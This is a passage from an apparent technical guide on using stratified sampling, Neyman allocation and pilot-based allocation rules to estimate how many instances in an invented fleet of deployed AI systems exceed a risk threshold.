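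Two of the practical rules apply directly to AI instances. Hidiroglou recommends a minimum number of units in each take-some stratum, so that non-response cannot leave one empty. In a fleet, non-response will occur when users delete their accounts between the draw and the test. The second rule sets a maximum sampling weight. If a developer tested 100 of the 70,000 light-use instances in the invented fleet, each would have a weight of 700, and a single exceedance would add 0.7 percentage points to an estimate whose true value is 1.49%.

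A business survey usually estimates a total such as sales, to which one large firm may contribute as much as thousands of small ones, but here the outcome, exceedance, is 0 or 1. The most heavily used instance therefore adds no more to the count than any other, which removes most of the case for a take-all stratum. In the invented fleet, Neyman allocation would call for testing every instance in stratum E only if the budget exceeded about 16,000 tests. Some business surveys also use a "take-none" stratum for the smallest firms because these add little to the total. The binary outcome removes the case for that too, since the 140 light-use instances above the threshold count as much as 140 heavy-use ones.

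The boundaries may also be in the wrong place. Both methods minimize the error in estimating average memory size, which the developer already knows exactly. Suppose that, in the frequency table above, 0.2% of instances with less than 12,000 tokens exceed the threshold and 25% of the rest do. The cumulative-root rule's cut at 2,000 tokens then separates instances with the same exceedance rate, and its heavy band mixes 6,725 low-risk instances with 4,375 high-risk ones. A single cut at 12,000 tokens gives 29% lower variance under Neyman allocation, with two strata instead of three.

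The problem arises even when the outcome is a quantity closely related to size. Baillargeon and Rivest used their designs for real-estate values to estimate municipal tax revenue, and the coefficient of variation rose from under 5% to about 7%. Rivest (2002) corrects for such mismatches in *A generalization of the Lavallée and Hidiroglou algorithm for stratification*. For a fleet, the cumulative-root rule is a reasonable starting point when the developer knows nothing about exceedance, but any evidence about where the rate rises should override it.

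### The cost of crossing variables

Crossing three usage bands, six domains and three tenant sizes gives 54 cells, so a budget of 1,000 tests divided equally allows fewer than 19 per cell. If 1% of the instances in a cell exceed the threshold, 18 tests have an 83% chance of finding none. The cell's estimated rate and variance would then both be zero, the same as for a cell where no instance can exceed the threshold.

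Some of the 54 cells will also be tiny. A cell with 50 instances in a fleet of 100,000 would get half a test under proportional allocation, but the developer needs at least one test to represent it and two to estimate its variance. A minimum of two tests per cell would use 108 of the 1,000 tests, leaving 892 to allocate.

Ballin and Barcaroli (2014), in *Joint determination of optimal stratification and sample allocation using genetic algorithm*, call the cells of a full cross "atomic strata" and look for the best way to merge them. Four cells can be grouped in 15 ways, ten in 115,975, and a hundred in about 5 × 10¹¹⁵, so they use a genetic algorithm. It starts with random groupings and calculates the sample each would need for the required precision, then combines and randomly alters the better ones over many rounds.

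Bombelli and Sacco (2025), in *A way to manage a stratification on continuous variables*, applied the accompanying software to a register of about a million Italian enterprises. The standard design crossed economic sector with fixed classes of turnover and employment, making 210 strata. The optimized design had 64. With a sample of about 15,000, the optimized design reduced the coefficient of variation for turnover from 1.00% to 0.71%, and it needed only 5,555 enterprises to match the precision the standard design achieved with 15,001. A fleet could expect a smaller gain, because turnover was both the quantity to be estimated and one of the stratifying variables. A developer can't stratify on the quantity it is estimating, because if it already knew each instance's exceedance, it wouldn't need the tests.

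### Merging cells by expected exceedance

Merging cells is much easier with a single 0/1 outcome than in a survey with many outcomes. The developer assigns each cell an expected exceedance rate, sorts the cells by that rate, and merges only neighbors. For given expected rates, no other grouping does better under either proportional or Neyman allocation. There are 292,825 ways to cut a sorted list of 54 cells into five strata, and a computer can try them all. The merged cells need not be similar in any other respect, so moderate use in software could be merged with heavy use in law.

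Under proportional allocation, merging cells with fleet shares W₁ and W₂ and rates p₁ and p₂ raises the variance by

(1/n) × [W₁W₂ / (W₁ + W₂)] × (p₁ − p₂)²

so only the gap between the rates matters, along with the sizes. Under Neyman allocation the level of the rates matters too, as the earlier mergers in the invented fleet showed. Consider two cells that each contain 2% of the fleet. Merging rates of 0.2% and 2% loses about 80 times as much precision as merging 20% and 21.8%, although both gaps are 1.8 percentage points. A rough guide is to compare the square roots of the rates, which are 0.04 and 0.14 in the first case and 0.45 and 0.47 in the second.

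The developer should keep cells it knows nothing about, such as a new domain or instances with missing records, out of the low-risk strata, because a risky cell placed there by mistake would get very few tests. The developer should also decide which cells to merge before the main tests begin. Merging cells afterwards because their results look alike would make the estimate seem more precise than it is.

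The expected rates are the weak point, because a pilot of 200 tests spread over 54 cells gives fewer than four tests per cell, far too few to rank the cells. The alternative is to predict each instance's risk from all the variables together and divide the predicted scores into bands. A simple regression with separate effects for usage, domain and tenant size has 10 numbers to estimate instead of 54. It can also include further variables, such as connected tools, without multiplying the cells.

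The regression does this by assuming that the effects combine in a regular way. If heavy use raises exceedance only in technical domains, a model without that interaction will place heavily used legal assistants in a band that is too high and heavily used security tools in one that is too low. A pilot that finds only a handful of exceedances also provides little data for estimating ten numbers. Bad predictions, like badly chosen variables, make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

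Merged cells are easier to explain to an auditor, and a developer can keep them the same from one quarter to the next, whereas retraining a score moves instances between bands. A score is better when there are many useful variables and enough past results to train on. *A tree-based approach to forming strata in multipurpose business surveys* (Benedetti, Espa and Lafratta, 2008) describes a compromise, which starts with the whole population and splits it step by step, choosing each split to minimize the sample required. The resulting strata have plain definitions, such as "software, with more than 8,000 tokens stored", and the method does not have to fill all 54 cells. A developer who must report on each domain could also follow the business-survey pattern, using a few broad domains as primary strata and bands of the risk score within each.

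### How many strata

The first few stratum boundaries bring most of the reduction in variance. In the invented fleet, if the developer knew the rates and merged the five strata in the best way, the variance under Neyman allocation would be 2% higher with four strata than with five, 8% higher with three and 19% higher with two.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tested different numbers of strata on a language-model benchmark. They estimated a model's performance on 3,000 questions from a sample of 50 to 800, and formed the strata from a single score, a smaller model's uncertainty about each question. The table gives the mean squared error as a percentage of the error under simple random sampling, averaged over five sample sizes.

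| Number of strata | Error relative to simple random sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | 88.5% |
| 3 | 85.8% |
| 5 | 83.7% |
| 8 | 85.5% |

Five strata did best on average, but not at every sample size. With 400 questions, three strata did better than five (85.4% against 86.9%), and with 800, two did almost as well as five. Each figure comes from 3,000 simulated samples, so noise could still move an average by about a point. The disadvantage of two strata is probably real, but the differences between three, five and eight may be partly due to chance. Liu and colleagues attribute the poorer result with eight strata to too few questions in each, which is plausible for a sample of 50 but less so for one of 800.

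This result is about benchmark questions and has not been tested on fleets. Wrong answers are probably much more common than exceedance, so a fleet would need more tests in each stratum to learn as much about the exceedance rate there. About five strata is a sensible starting point for 1,000 tests, and a developer should add a sixth only if it has a specific reason to expect that stratum's rate to differ.

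### When stratifying gains nothing, or hurts

If every stratum has the same exceedance rate, stratifying increases the variance very slightly. Klaassen and Lenstra (2008) calculated this effect for 0/1 outcomes in *Why stratification may hurt, & how much*. Sampling without replacement is slightly more precise than sampling with replacement because it never tests the same instance twice, and this advantage grows with sample size. Dividing one large sample into many small ones loses some of that advantage. Under proportional allocation, the variance is at least (N − 1)/(N − m) times that of a simple random sample, where N is the number of instances and m the number of strata. For 100,000 instances and 54 equal strata, the factor is a negligible 1.0005.

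Allocating tests out of proportion to stratum size can make an estimate much less precise. Suppose a developer gives each of the five strata in the invented fleet 200 tests, expecting their rates to differ widely, but the true rate turns out to be 1.49% in all of them. Stratum A contains 70% of the instances but receives only 20% of the tests. The variance is then 2.7 times that of a simple random sample of the same size, so the 1,000 tests give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 370.

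Klaassen and Lenstra also show that the variance under proportional allocation never exceeds p(1 − p)/n, whatever the rates in the strata. For a large fleet, this bound is almost exactly the variance of simple random sampling. The bound is guaranteed only when the allocation is exactly proportional, which is impossible if some cells are due only a fraction of a test. With a few large strata, rounding hardly matters, and a developer who doesn't know which are risky can stratify proportionally with little or no loss of precision.

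## Dividing the tests among strata with Neyman's formula

Once the strata are fixed, the developer has to decide how many tests each one gets. The best split depends on each stratum's size and exceedance rate. This section treats the rates as known, although a real developer would have to estimate them first.

### The variance of a stratified estimate

Suppose the developer tests n_h of the N_h instances in stratum h. The share of those that exceed, multiplied by the stratum's share of the fleet, W_h = N_h/N, is the stratum's contribution to the estimate, and adding up the contributions gives the estimate for the whole fleet. The developer draws independently in each stratum, so the variance of the total is the sum of the variances. Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, a standard textbook, gives it as

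V = Σ W_h² (S_h² / n_h)(1 − n_h/N_h)

Here S_h is the standard deviation of the outcome within the stratum, which for exceedance is √(p_h(1 − p_h)). Cochran's exact definition divides by N_h − 1 instead of N_h, but this changes S_h² by at most about 0.1% in a stratum of 1,000 or more instances. The last factor shrinks to zero as the tests cover the whole stratum, because no sampling error remains.

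Multiplying out the brackets gives

V = Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h − (1/N) Σ W_h S_h²

The subtracted term doesn't depend on how the developer divides the tests, so the task is to minimize Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h for a fixed total n.

### Deriving the allocation

Let S̄ = Σ W_h S_h, the average standard deviation across the fleet. Then

Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h = S̄²/n + Σ n_h (W_h S_h / n_h − S̄/n)²

which the reader can check by expanding the square. The term S̄²/n does not depend on the allocation. The sum after it cannot be negative, and it is zero only when W_h S_h / n_h equals S̄/n in every stratum. The best allocation is therefore

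n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_i S_i

This is Neyman allocation. Neyman found it by a rearrangement of this kind, according to Wright's *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification* (2014). Cochran instead uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to minimize the product of variance and cost. His proof also shows that the same proportions give the smallest error for a given budget and the smallest budget for a given error.

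### What the formula favors

Dividing both sides by N_h shows that the sampling fraction n_h/N_h, the share of a stratum's instances that the developer tests, is proportional to S_h alone. Two strata with the same exceedance rate get the same fraction even if one is a hundred times larger. The table shows how the fraction changes with the rate.

| Exceedance rate | S_h | Sampling fraction relative to a stratum at 1% |
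|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 1.0 |

The fraction peaks at an exceedance rate of 50% and falls equally on both sides. A stratum where 99% of instances exceed needs no more tests than one of the same size where 1% do, even though it may be the most dangerous in the fleet, because a small sample is enough to establish that nearly all of its instances exceed. Klaassen and Lenstra note that the stratified estimate has no error when, in every stratum, either all instances exceed or none do.

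When exceedance is rare, 1 − p_h is close to 1, so S_h is close to √p_h. A stratum with a hundred times the exceedance rate of another therefore gets only about ten times the sampling fraction. Testing in proportion to the rate itself would put far too many tests into the riskiest strata.

The curve is also nearly flat between rates of 20% and 80%, where S_h stays between 0.4 and 0.5, so the developer can allocate tests to a high-risk stratum fairly well without knowing its rate precisely. The rate matters more when events are rare, since a stratum at 0.8% should get twice the sampling fraction of one at 0.2%.

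### Allocating 1,000 tests in the example fleet

The table applies the formula to the invented fleet of 100,000 instances.

| Stratum | Instances | S_h | N_h × S_h | Tests, proportional | Tests, Neyman | Sampling fraction, Neyman | Expected exceedances found, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: light use | 70,000 | 0.045 | 3,127 | 700 | 392 | 0.6% | 0.8 |
| B: moderate use, general domains | 20,000 | 0.099 | 1,990 | 200 | 249 | 1.2% | 2.5 |
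| C: moderate use, technical domains | 6,000 | 0.218 | 1,308 | 60 | 164 | 2.7% | 8.2 |
| D: heavy technical use, small tenants | 3,000 | 0.357 | 1,071 | 30 | 134 | 4.5% | 20.1 |
| E: heavy technical use, large tenants | 1,000 | 0.490 | 490 | 10 | 61 | 6.1% | 24.4 |
| Whole fleet | 100,000 | | 7,986 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 56.0 |

The sample should contain about 56 exceedances, compared with 15 in a simple random sample. Most come from D and E, whose instances the developer tests at several times the average rate. The sampling weights, about 16 in E and 179 in A, correct for this oversampling.

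Stratum A still gets the most tests, 392. Its sampling fraction is the lowest, about an eleventh of E's, but it has 70 times as many instances as E. There is a 46% chance that none of A's tests finds an exceedance, but each exceedance found adds 0.18 percentage points to the estimate for the fleet, so A remains a large source of error. Under Neyman allocation, each stratum's share of the variance is almost exactly its share of the tests, so A accounts for 39% of the variance, although it has only 9% of the instances above the threshold.

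The next table compares four ways of using 1,000 tests. The last column gives the number of tests each would need to match the precision of Neyman allocation with 1,000.

| Design | Standard error (percentage points) | Tests needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 0.38 | 2,300 |
| Stratified, proportional allocation | 0.35 | 1,950 |
| Stratified, 200 tests per stratum | 0.29 | 1,320 |
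| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 0.25 | 1,000 |

With Neyman allocation, the range within two standard errors of the truth is about 1.0% to 2.0%, or 1,000 to 2,000 dangerous instances, compared with 700 to 2,300 under simple random sampling. To reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true share, the developer would need about 2,700 tests, compared with about 6,200 under simple random sampling.

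Most of this gain comes from the uneven allocation. Stratifying with proportional allocation removes 15% of the variance of a simple random sample, and moving to Neyman allocation removes another 41%. The second saving equals

(1/n) Σ W_h (S_h − S̄)²

so it depends on how much the standard deviations differ between strata. If they were all equal, Neyman allocation would be the same as proportional allocation and save nothing more.

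Giving every stratum 200 tests is more precise here than proportional allocation because it moves tests from A to the mixed strata, as Neyman's formula does. The developer cannot rely on this advantage, since the same split is much less precise than simple random sampling if the five rates are equal.

Cochran gives an example using the 1930 populations of 64 large US cities. The 16 largest cities form one stratum and the other 48 form another, and the variance among the largest is nearly ten times that among the rest. For a sample of 24 cities, the standard error of the estimated total population is 2.4 million with simple random sampling, 1.4 million with proportional allocation and 1.0 million with 12 cities from each stratum. Neyman's formula gives 12.2 and 11.8, which round to 12 each, so the equal split is also the best one in this case.

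The gains were smaller when Liu and colleagues estimated a language model's performance on benchmark questions. With five strata, the error was 90.9% of that of simple random sampling under equal allocation, 91.4% under proportional allocation, and 82.8% under Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. Knowing the standard deviations therefore roughly doubled the benefit of stratifying, but the total reduction in error was 17%, compared with 57% in the invented fleet, probably because the standard deviations differed less among the strata of questions. The results for individual sample sizes are also noisy. At 100 questions, Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations had a larger error than an approximation to it (85.7% against 80.7%), although in theory it is the best possible allocation for those strata.

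### When some tests cost more than others

Some instances may be more expensive to test. A large tenant's instance might be connected to internal databases and tools, for example, and the developer would have to build a safe copy of them before running the test. Cochran's simplest cost model is

C = c₀ + Σ c_h n_h

where c_h is the cost of one test in stratum h and c₀ is a fixed overhead, such as the cost of writing the tasks. The overhead reduces the money left for testing but does not change how the developer should divide it. The best allocation is

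n_h ∝ N_h S_h / √c_h

The square root appears because of diminishing returns. One more test in a stratum lowers the variance by about W_h² S_h² / n_h², so the reduction per dollar is W_h² S_h² / (c_h n_h²). The allocation is best when this reduction per dollar is the same in every stratum, since otherwise the developer could lower the variance further by moving money from one stratum to another. Setting the reductions per dollar equal and taking square roots gives the formula.

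If C is the budget left after the overhead, then, as Wright (2019) shows in *Direct Proof of Exact Sample Allocation Optimality with Cost Constraints*, the number of tests is

n_h = C × (N_h S_h / √c_h) / Σ N_i S_i √c_i

Suppose a test in stratum E costs 4 units, a test anywhere else costs 1, and the budget is 1,000 units.

| Stratum | Tests at equal cost | Tests when E costs four times as much | Units spent |
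|---|---|---|---|
| A | 392 | 369 | 369 |
| B | 249 | 235 | 235 |
| C | 164 | 154 | 154 |
| D | 134 | 126 | 126 |
| E | 61 | 29 | 116 |
| Whole fleet | 1,000 | 913 | 1,000 |

The number of tests in E falls by about half, but spending on E almost doubles. The standard error rises from 0.25 to 0.27 percentage points.

The correction for cost makes little difference in this example. A developer who ignored it and kept the original proportions could afford about 845 tests, and the variance would be 5% higher. The blog post *Neyman Allocation, only exact* divides by the cost instead of its square root, which would give E only 15 tests and also raise the variance by 5%. For a fixed budget, ignoring the costs and dividing by the full cost always raise the variance by the same amount. The correction would matter more if the costs differed more, or if the expensive strata took up a larger part of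 the budget.

Under the linear model, the tenth test in a stratum costs as much as the first. Cochran notes that this fails for surveys with substantial travel between units, where costs grow more slowly than the number of visits. Testing costs in a fleet could also grow more slowly than the number of tests if the developer can reuse one tenant's test environment for that tenant's other instances.

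### When a stratum runs out of instances

The formula can allocate more tests to a stratum than it has instances. With 20,000 tests, it allocates 1,227 to stratum E, which has only 1,000 instances. The developer should test all of them, which makes E a take-all stratum, and apply the formula again to divide the other 19,000 tests among the remaining strata. This gives 7,927 to A, 5,044 to B, 3,314 to C and 2,715 to D. Stratum E then adds nothing to the sampling error, and the standard error for the fleet is 0.044 percentage points.

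A budget of 1,000 tests could not exhaust any stratum in this fleet. A stratum's sampling fraction is n × S_h / Σ N_i S_i, and S_h is never much above 0.5, so even a stratum with a rate of 50% would have only about 6% of its instances tested, however small it was. Exhausting a stratum is more likely in a small fleet, such as one made up of customers' adapters. An invented example is a fleet of 2,000 adapters with a budget of 1,000 tests.

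| Adapters | Share that exceeds | First allocation | Second allocation | Final allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1% | 467 | 499 | 500 |
| 400 | 10% | 376 | 401 | 400 (all) |
| 100 | 50% | 157 | 100 (all) | 100 (all) |

The first allocation assigns too many tests only to the group of 100. Capping that group frees 57 tests, and redistributing them pushes the group of 400 just over its limit. The developer therefore has to check the limits again after every round.

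Survey statisticians call this procedure the recursive Neyman algorithm. It had long been popular in practice when Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak (2021) proved that it is optimal, which they described as an open question, in *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation*. In their example, 8,000 tests are divided among 20 strata with a limit of 1,000 each. One stratum's calculated share is less than half its limit in the first round, 90% in the second and just over 100% in the third, because each round redistributes the surplus from strata that have reached their limits.

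Standard software applies the same kind of cap. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* takes all available units from an over-allocated stratum and divides the rest of the sample proportionally among the others. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which estimates how often a model's outputs are correct, also allocates by √(p(1 − p)) and limits each stratum to the outputs it has left.

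### Whole numbers of tests

Neyman's formula rarely gives whole numbers. For the invented fleet, it gives 391.6, 249.2, 163.7, 134.1 and 61.3. Wright (2017) points out in *Exact optimal sample allocation* that rounding such figures does not guarantee the smallest possible variance.

Wright (2014) gives an example with three strata of 47, 61 and 41 units and a sample of 10. Neyman's formula gives 4.70, 3.66 and 1.64. The usual way to round is to keep the whole parts, 4, 3 and 1, and give the two leftover units to the strata with the largest fractions. This produces 5, 4 and 1, and the estimated total has a variance of 97,013. Allocating 4, 4 and 2 instead lowers that variance to 94,610 and gives every stratum the two units needed to estimate the variance within it.

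Wright's exact method never needs rounding. It starts with one test in each stratum and then adds tests one at a time. If a stratum already has m tests, one more lowers the variance of the estimated total by

(N_h S_h)² / (m(m + 1))

so the next test goes to the stratum where N_h S_h / √(m(m + 1)) is largest. In the invented fleet, after the first five tests, A has the highest value at 3,127/√2 = 2,211 and gets the sixth. Its value then drops to 3,127/√6 = 1,277. B's is 1,990/√2 = 1,407, so B gets the seventh. The eighth goes to A and the ninth to C.

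Assigning each test to the stratum where it reduces variance most gives the best final allocation, although always taking the largest immediate gain can lead to a poor result in many other problems. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) give a short proof in *TS-Neyman*. The total reduction in variance is the sum of the gains from the individual tests, and within each stratum every gain is smaller than the one before. Adding tests in order of gain therefore picks the largest gains available, so no other allocation of the same number of tests can reduce variance more.

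The United States uses the same calculation to divide the 435 seats of the House of Representatives among the 50 states, with each state's population in place of N_h S_h. Wright (2012) showed the connection in *The Equivalence of Neyman Optimum Allocation for Sampling and Equal Proportions*. Each state must have at least one seat, just as each stratum must have at least one test.

For 1,000 tests and five strata, the exact method gives the same allocation as ordinary rounding. Wesołowski and colleagues compared the two on artificial populations with 507 and 969 strata and samples of more than 50,000, and the variances agreed to five decimal places. *Neyman Allocation, only exact* also concludes that rounding would almost never matter much. The exact method is more useful when there are many strata with only a few tests each. The US Census Bureau's Service Annual Survey has 391 strata, and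 rounding each stratum's allocation up could add almost 391 units to the sample.

Rounding can also push the total cost over the budget. In an example from Wright (2019), a test costs $4, $1 or $9 depending on the stratum, and the budget is $55. The cost formula gives 4.36, 3.91 and 3.74 tests, but rounding these to 4, 4 and 4 costs $56. Wright's exact algorithm for this case adds tests in order of the reduction in variance per dollar and stops when the next one would exceed the budget. It ends at 4, 4 and 3 tests, with $8 unspent and a variance of 106,294. No allocation costing $47 or less has a lower variance, but 4, 3 and 4 tests would use the whole $55 and reduce the variance to 90,127. With a budget large enough for hundreds of tests, the unspent amount would be too small to matter.

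Wright's *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms* (2016) adapts the method to a target precision by adding tests until the variance is low enough. Raim's *allocation* (2025) provides R code for the fixed-sample and target-precision versions. Both versions accept a minimum and a maximum number of tests for each stratum. The maximum can be the number of instances, which handles take-all strata automatically, or a lower number if the developer can run only a limited number of tests of one kind.

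## Allocating tests when exceedance rates are unknown

Neyman's formula requires each stratum's exceedance rate, which is what the tests are meant to find. The developer can estimate the rates with a pilot that tests a few instances in each stratum, then put the estimates into the formula. When exceedance is rare, this method, called a plug-in rule, can do much worse than an allocation that ignores the rates.

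### How a small pilot fails

Suppose a developer with 1,000 tests for the invented fleet uses 250 of them in a pilot, 50 in each stratum. In stratum A, 0.2% of instances exceed the threshold, so the chance of finding none in 50 tests is 0.998⁵⁰, or 90%. If the pilot finds none, the estimated rate and standard deviation are both zero, and the formula gives no further tests to the stratum that should get the most. In stratum B, where the rate is 1%, the chance of finding none is 61%.

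In 55% of pilots, the tests find no exceedances in either A or B. If the developer then puts the other 750 tests into C, D and E and combines all the results, the estimate will average about 1.15%, because it leaves out the 340 instances above the threshold in A and B. Its calculated standard error is about 0.09 percentage points, so the true share of 1.49% lies well outside the reported range. The developer cannot see this problem in the results, because a stratum with no observed exceedances also adds nothing to the calculated error.

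The pilot can also overestimate A's rate. In 9% of pilots, exactly one of the 50 instances from A exceeds. The estimated rate is then 2%, ten times the true one, and A gets about two thirds of the tests instead of 39%. This error is much less harmful than an underestimate, raising the variance by about 35%.

A bigger pilot would be impractical. The developer would need about 1,150 tests in A, more than the whole budget, to have a 90% chance of finding even one exceedance there.

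Economists have studied the same problem in experiments with a treatment group and a control group. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, showed that with a small pilot, the plug-in rule can be less precise than an equal split, however large the main experiment is. This happens when the groups have similar variances or when the outcome has high kurtosis, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of its variance. An exceedance outcome recorded as 0 or 1, with a rate of 0.2%, has a kurtosis of about 500, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

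Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, proved that the plug-in rule's worst-case loss has no upper limit for any finite pilot. In simulations based on four field experiments, the rule's average loss after a 30-person pilot was infinite in six of nine designs, because the rule sometimes left a group with no observations. Yamin's final estimate does not use the pilot data. Adding them would keep the error finite but bring back the bias described above.

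### Rates from the last round

A developer that repeats its tests every quarter can allocate them by the rates it found last time, without running extra tests. The old rates affect only how many tests each stratum gets, so an estimate based on the new tests is unbiased even if the rates have changed.

Allocating tests by moderately wrong rates increases the variance only a little. Suppose the rate in stratum A has risen from 0.2% to 0.8% since the last round and the developer still allocates by the old figure. The variance is then 12% higher than under the best allocation for the new rates.

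But past rates become less reliable as instances store more memories or keep learning from feedback, and a new base model could make them irrelevant immediately. The developer can allow for this by scaling the old counts down, for example by treating 4 exceedances in 400 tests as 1 in 100. A stratum where the last round found no exceedances, or a new domain with no history, is a bigger problem because the developer faces the same false zero as after a pilot.

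### Smoothing and floors

The simplest way to avoid a false zero is to add a small imaginary count to the pilot results. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, the October 2026 study of how often a model's outputs are correct, uses

(X + ½) / (m + 1)

where X is the number of successes among m pilot tests. With no exceedances in 50 tests, the smoothed rate is 0.98%. This is almost exactly right for stratum B and about five times too high for A. A's standard deviation is then only about 2.2 times too high.

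The study's pilot has 10 tests per stratum. In the invented fleet, a pilot of that size has a 53% chance of finding no exceedances in A, B or C. All three would then get the same smoothed rate, and the developer would divide the tests among them in proportion to their size. Smoothing therefore falls back on a safe allocation when the pilot contains little information.

Another remedy is to set a minimum number of tests for each stratum. For example, the developer could allocate half of the tests proportionally and the other half by the plug-in rule. Every stratum then gets at least half its proportional share, so the variance cannot be much more than twice that of proportional allocation, whatever the pilot results.

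The table compares these rules after a fairly typical pilot of 50 tests per stratum, which finds 0, 1, 3, 7 and 20 exceedances in strata A to E. The pilot is used only to allocate 1,000 new tests, and the estimate comes from those new tests.

| Rule | Tests in A | Tests in E | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, with at least 2 tests per stratum | 2 | 85 | 2.2 |
| Smoothed rates | 517 | 37 | 0.26 |
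| Half proportional, half plug-in | 350 | 48 | 0.26 |
| Proportional | 700 | 10 | 0.35 |
| Neyman with the true rates | 392 | 61 | 0.25 |

The plug-in rule's error comes almost entirely from the two tests in A. Nearly always, neither test shows an exceedance, and the estimate is slightly too low. In 0.4% of samples, one of them does, which adds 35 percentage points to the estimate.

Yamin calls a fixed floor a blunt safeguard. A high floor keeps the allocation away from the best one even after a large pilot has estimated the variances precisely, and a low floor gives little protection. Yamin instead calculates a confidence interval for each group's variance and picks the allocation whose worst loss within those intervals is smallest. This gives proportional allocation across strata when the pilot is uninformative and approaches Neyman allocation as the intervals narrow. In the stratified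 simulation, a pilot of 30 made the plug-in rule's variance 72% higher than the ideal, compared with 5.6% for a design that ignored the pilot. With a pilot of 500, Yamin's rule achieved 47% of the possible gain and the plug-in rule 31%. Yamin's method needs a numerical optimization for each allocation, which is more work than adding half a count.

With many strata, the developer can also use the pilot results from all of them to estimate each stratum's rate. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, treated each benchmark task as a stratum and each run of the model on it as a test. They assumed that the success rates of all tasks come from one common distribution, estimated that distribution from the whole pilot, and moved each task's estimated rate toward the average. Compared with an equal number of runs per task, allocating runs by these adjusted rates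 lowered the variance by 12.8% with an average of 8 runs per task and by 33.6% with 64. The plug-in rule lowered it by only 5.7–8.5%, even though the researchers chose its pilot size with hindsight. Allocating runs by the true rates would have lowered it by about 60%.

Their benchmarks had 19 to 100 tasks each. Five strata would give much less information about a common distribution, so pooling is more promising for a developer who keeps all 54 cells of a full cross.

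Smoothing corrects the allocation, but reusing pilot results in the estimate can still bias it. If a stratum's pilot happens to find no exceedances, the stratum gets fewer further tests, so its low pilot result keeps more weight in a simple average than a high one would. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* avoids this bias by counting each pilot instance only as itself and using the later tests to estimate the rest of the stratum. However, 50 pilot tests in A then represent just 50 of its 70,000 instances. Shen and colleagues instead give the whole pilot a weight fixed before any results arrive, which also avoids bias and makes more use of the data.

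### A cheap proxy

A developer may be able to predict which strata are mixed without running any full tests. Liu and colleagues, who formed their strata from a smaller model's uncertainty about each benchmark question, also used that model to allocate the tests. It answered each question ten times, and they calculated the share of its answers that agreed with the most common one. The average of this share in stratum h, p_h, takes the place of the unknown success rate:

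n_h ∝ N_h × (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75)

The 0.75 offset keeps a stratum in the sample even if the smaller model's outputs always agree with each other.

The resulting error was 83.7% of that of simple random sampling, close to the 82.8% obtained with the true standard deviations and well below the 91.4% for proportional allocation. Across four benchmarks with different pairs of models, the method needed 15–28% fewer labeled answers than simple random sampling for the same precision. On MMLU-Redux, a set of academic questions, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 under simple random sampling.

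The offset would not suit a fleet where exceedance is rare. It is larger than any stratum's standard deviation, so adding it makes the strata look alike. In the invented fleet, the developer would test E at 1.6 times the rate of A, although the best ratio is 11. Even with the true rates in the formula, the standard error would be 0.32 percentage points, closer to the error under proportional allocation (0.35) than under Neyman allocation (0.25). Liu and colleagues found little difference between offsets of 0.5 and 1 and worse results at 2 and 5, but they did not try offsets below 0.5.

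For AI instances, the natural proxy is a shortened capability test. If it cost 1% as much as the full test, 200 short tests in each of five strata would cost as much as 10 full tests. The short test need not classify every instance correctly, but it must be hard enough to show differences near the threshold. If every instance in strata A and B fails all the short tasks, the result is another false zero.

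If every instance had a proxy score, the scores could also be used in the estimate itself. In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) studied essays that a language model scores in full and humans score in part. Their estimate starts with the model's scores and corrects for the average error found in the human-scored sample. The best allocation then depends on how much the errors vary within each stratum, so humans score more essays where the model is less reliable.

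In the 810 simulated scenarios, most of the gain from stratifying came when the model's average error differed between strata. Neyman allocation improved only modestly on proportional allocation, even though it used the true error variances. Screening the whole fleet is also expensive. If a short test costs 1% as much as a full one, screening 100,000 instances would cost as much as the 1,000 full tests.

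### TS-Neyman

Sequential allocation uses every result to decide where the next test goes. The simplest version, greedy plug-in, always picks the stratum where one more test seems to reduce the variance most. If a stratum's variance is wrongly estimated as zero, this rule never tests that stratum again, so the error is never corrected.

Morikawa and colleagues solve this with TS-Neyman, an algorithm published in June 2026. TS stands for Thompson sampling, an old method for making choices while still learning about the options.

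1. Test a few units in each stratum, at least two.
2. For each stratum, calculate a probability distribution for the unknown variance. It is wide after a few tests and narrow after many.
3. Draw one random value, v_h, from each distribution.
4. Calculate N_h² v_h / (n_h(n_h + 1)) for each stratum, where n_h is the number of tests so far. This is the gain from one more test in Wright's exact method, with v_h in place of the true variance.
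5. Test one more unit from the stratum with the largest value, update its distribution, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The distribution in step 2 centers roughly on

(ν₀s₀² + (n_h − 1)s_h²) / (ν₀ + n_h − 1)

where s_h² is the variance observed so far, s₀² is a starting guess and ν₀ sets how much the guess counts. With s₀² = 0.25 and ν₀ = 2, a stratum with no exceedances in 50 tests gets a value of 0.0098, nearly the same as adding half a count. The random draws provide further protection. A stratum with few tests has a wide distribution and will sometimes draw a high variance, which earns it another test.

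Morikawa and colleagues proved that the shares of tests approach Neyman's as the number of tests grows, but this proof gives little information about a budget of 1,000 tests. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) notes that earlier theory mostly concerned such large-sample limits, and reports no known work showing when adaptive sampling beats an equal split with a limited sample.

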